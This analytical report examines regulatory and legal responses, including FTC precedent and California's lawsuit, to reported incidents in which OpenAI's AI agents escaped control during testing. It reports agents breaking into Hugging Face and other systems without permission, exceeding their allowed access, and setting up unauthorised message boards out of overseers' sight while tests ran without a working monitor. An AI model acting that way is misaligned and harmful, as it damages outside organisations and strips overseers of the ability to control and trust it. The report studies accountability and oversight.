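The FTC would have a much weaker case over the quality of a company's controls than over a factual claim, such as having a board committee, because whether controls are "robust" is a matter of opinion. It would also have to persuade a court that ordinary customers care about how a company tests models they have never used. Business customers probably do care, now that a test has led to an attack on another company.

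The FTC's history with Facebook suggests what such a case could achieve and what could go wrong. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and accepted an order that required regular outside assessments. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do them. PwC's assessment for 2015 to 2017 found the company's privacy controls effective, even though Facebook knew during that period that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on its users. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating the order. A new order gave the FTC the right to approve the assessor, and barred assessments that relied mainly on what Facebook's managers said.

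So the FTC could turn a vague promise into a binding order with a reasonably independent assessor, but last time that took seven years and required a scandal. It may also hesitate to punish companies over an agreement that the president signed alongside them. It is already investigating the AI industry, but *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) cautions that such investigations can take years.

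### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into systems without permission. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public about it. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

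The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That question was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which deals with conduct that harms a whole community. It does not cite SB 53. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state's nuisance argument is that unsafe tests could hurt companies, public bodies and people online more than they benefit society.

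These older laws have some advantages for the state. SB 53 provides only for fines, while the Unfair Competition Law lets a judge order changes. The state also doesn't need to prove which reading of an ambiguous safety framework is right, because it can compare what OpenAI told the public with what OpenAI did. But neither law was written for AI, and a judge may doubt that a laboratory test is a public nuisance in the way a polluting factory is.

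California is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation oversees. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000. But a court could count violations differently. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants. OpenAI has made many public statements about safety to a very large number of people, so the possible total is hard to estimate.

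OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That doesn't mean there were 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face, because some of these cases may have been minor. The public can't tell how many were, because OpenAI hasn't published a full list. Bonta refers to "80 known incidents", which makes them sound more alike than the evidence shows.

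OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he lists steps the company has taken since July, including strengthening its safeguards and publishing both its own and independent reports. He also told Myrow that OpenAI had found no other incident as severe. His complaint that OpenAI is being singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic's models have also broken into real organisations during tests. But it is a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI misled people, which depends on what OpenAI itself said. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

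### What a court can compel

Before it sued OpenAI, Bonta's office opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena around the start of October as part of a broader inquiry, described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state says it doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and told Myrow that it had briefed the office several times. Both accounts could be true, since a company can give briefings without handing over the documents an investigator wants.

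The lawsuit gives the state stronger tools. In discovery, the stage before a trial when each side must produce evidence, California can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. If OpenAI refuses, a judge can decide whether its reasons are good enough and punish it if they aren't. But under its agreements with outside evaluators, OpenAI decides what they see. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened".

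A fuller account could establish facts that voluntary reviews have left out, including when OpenAI's staff first noticed the unauthorised message boards, who decided to run the tests without a working monitor, and whether anyone warned that the company was breaking its Preparedness Framework. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October and the managers who dismissed them could testify without asking the company's permission. The state could also get the complete list of incidents and compare it with what OpenAI told the public at the time.

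But the state would see much more than the public. OpenAI can withhold its lawyers' confidential advice and ask the judge to seal trade secrets and security details. Documents that neither side files in court usually stay private. A trial would make far more public, but Myrow points out that a settlement could prevent one. If California accepted only a payment and a promise to do better, the public might learn almost nothing from the case. A settlement that included a published statement of facts could resolve some of the disputes about what OpenAI knew.

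A judge could also order OpenAI to accept an outside monitor. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general sought something close to this, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it. Companies usually pay for court-ordered monitors, but these monitors have much less to fear from the company because they answer to the judge and the company can't dismiss them for an unwelcome report.
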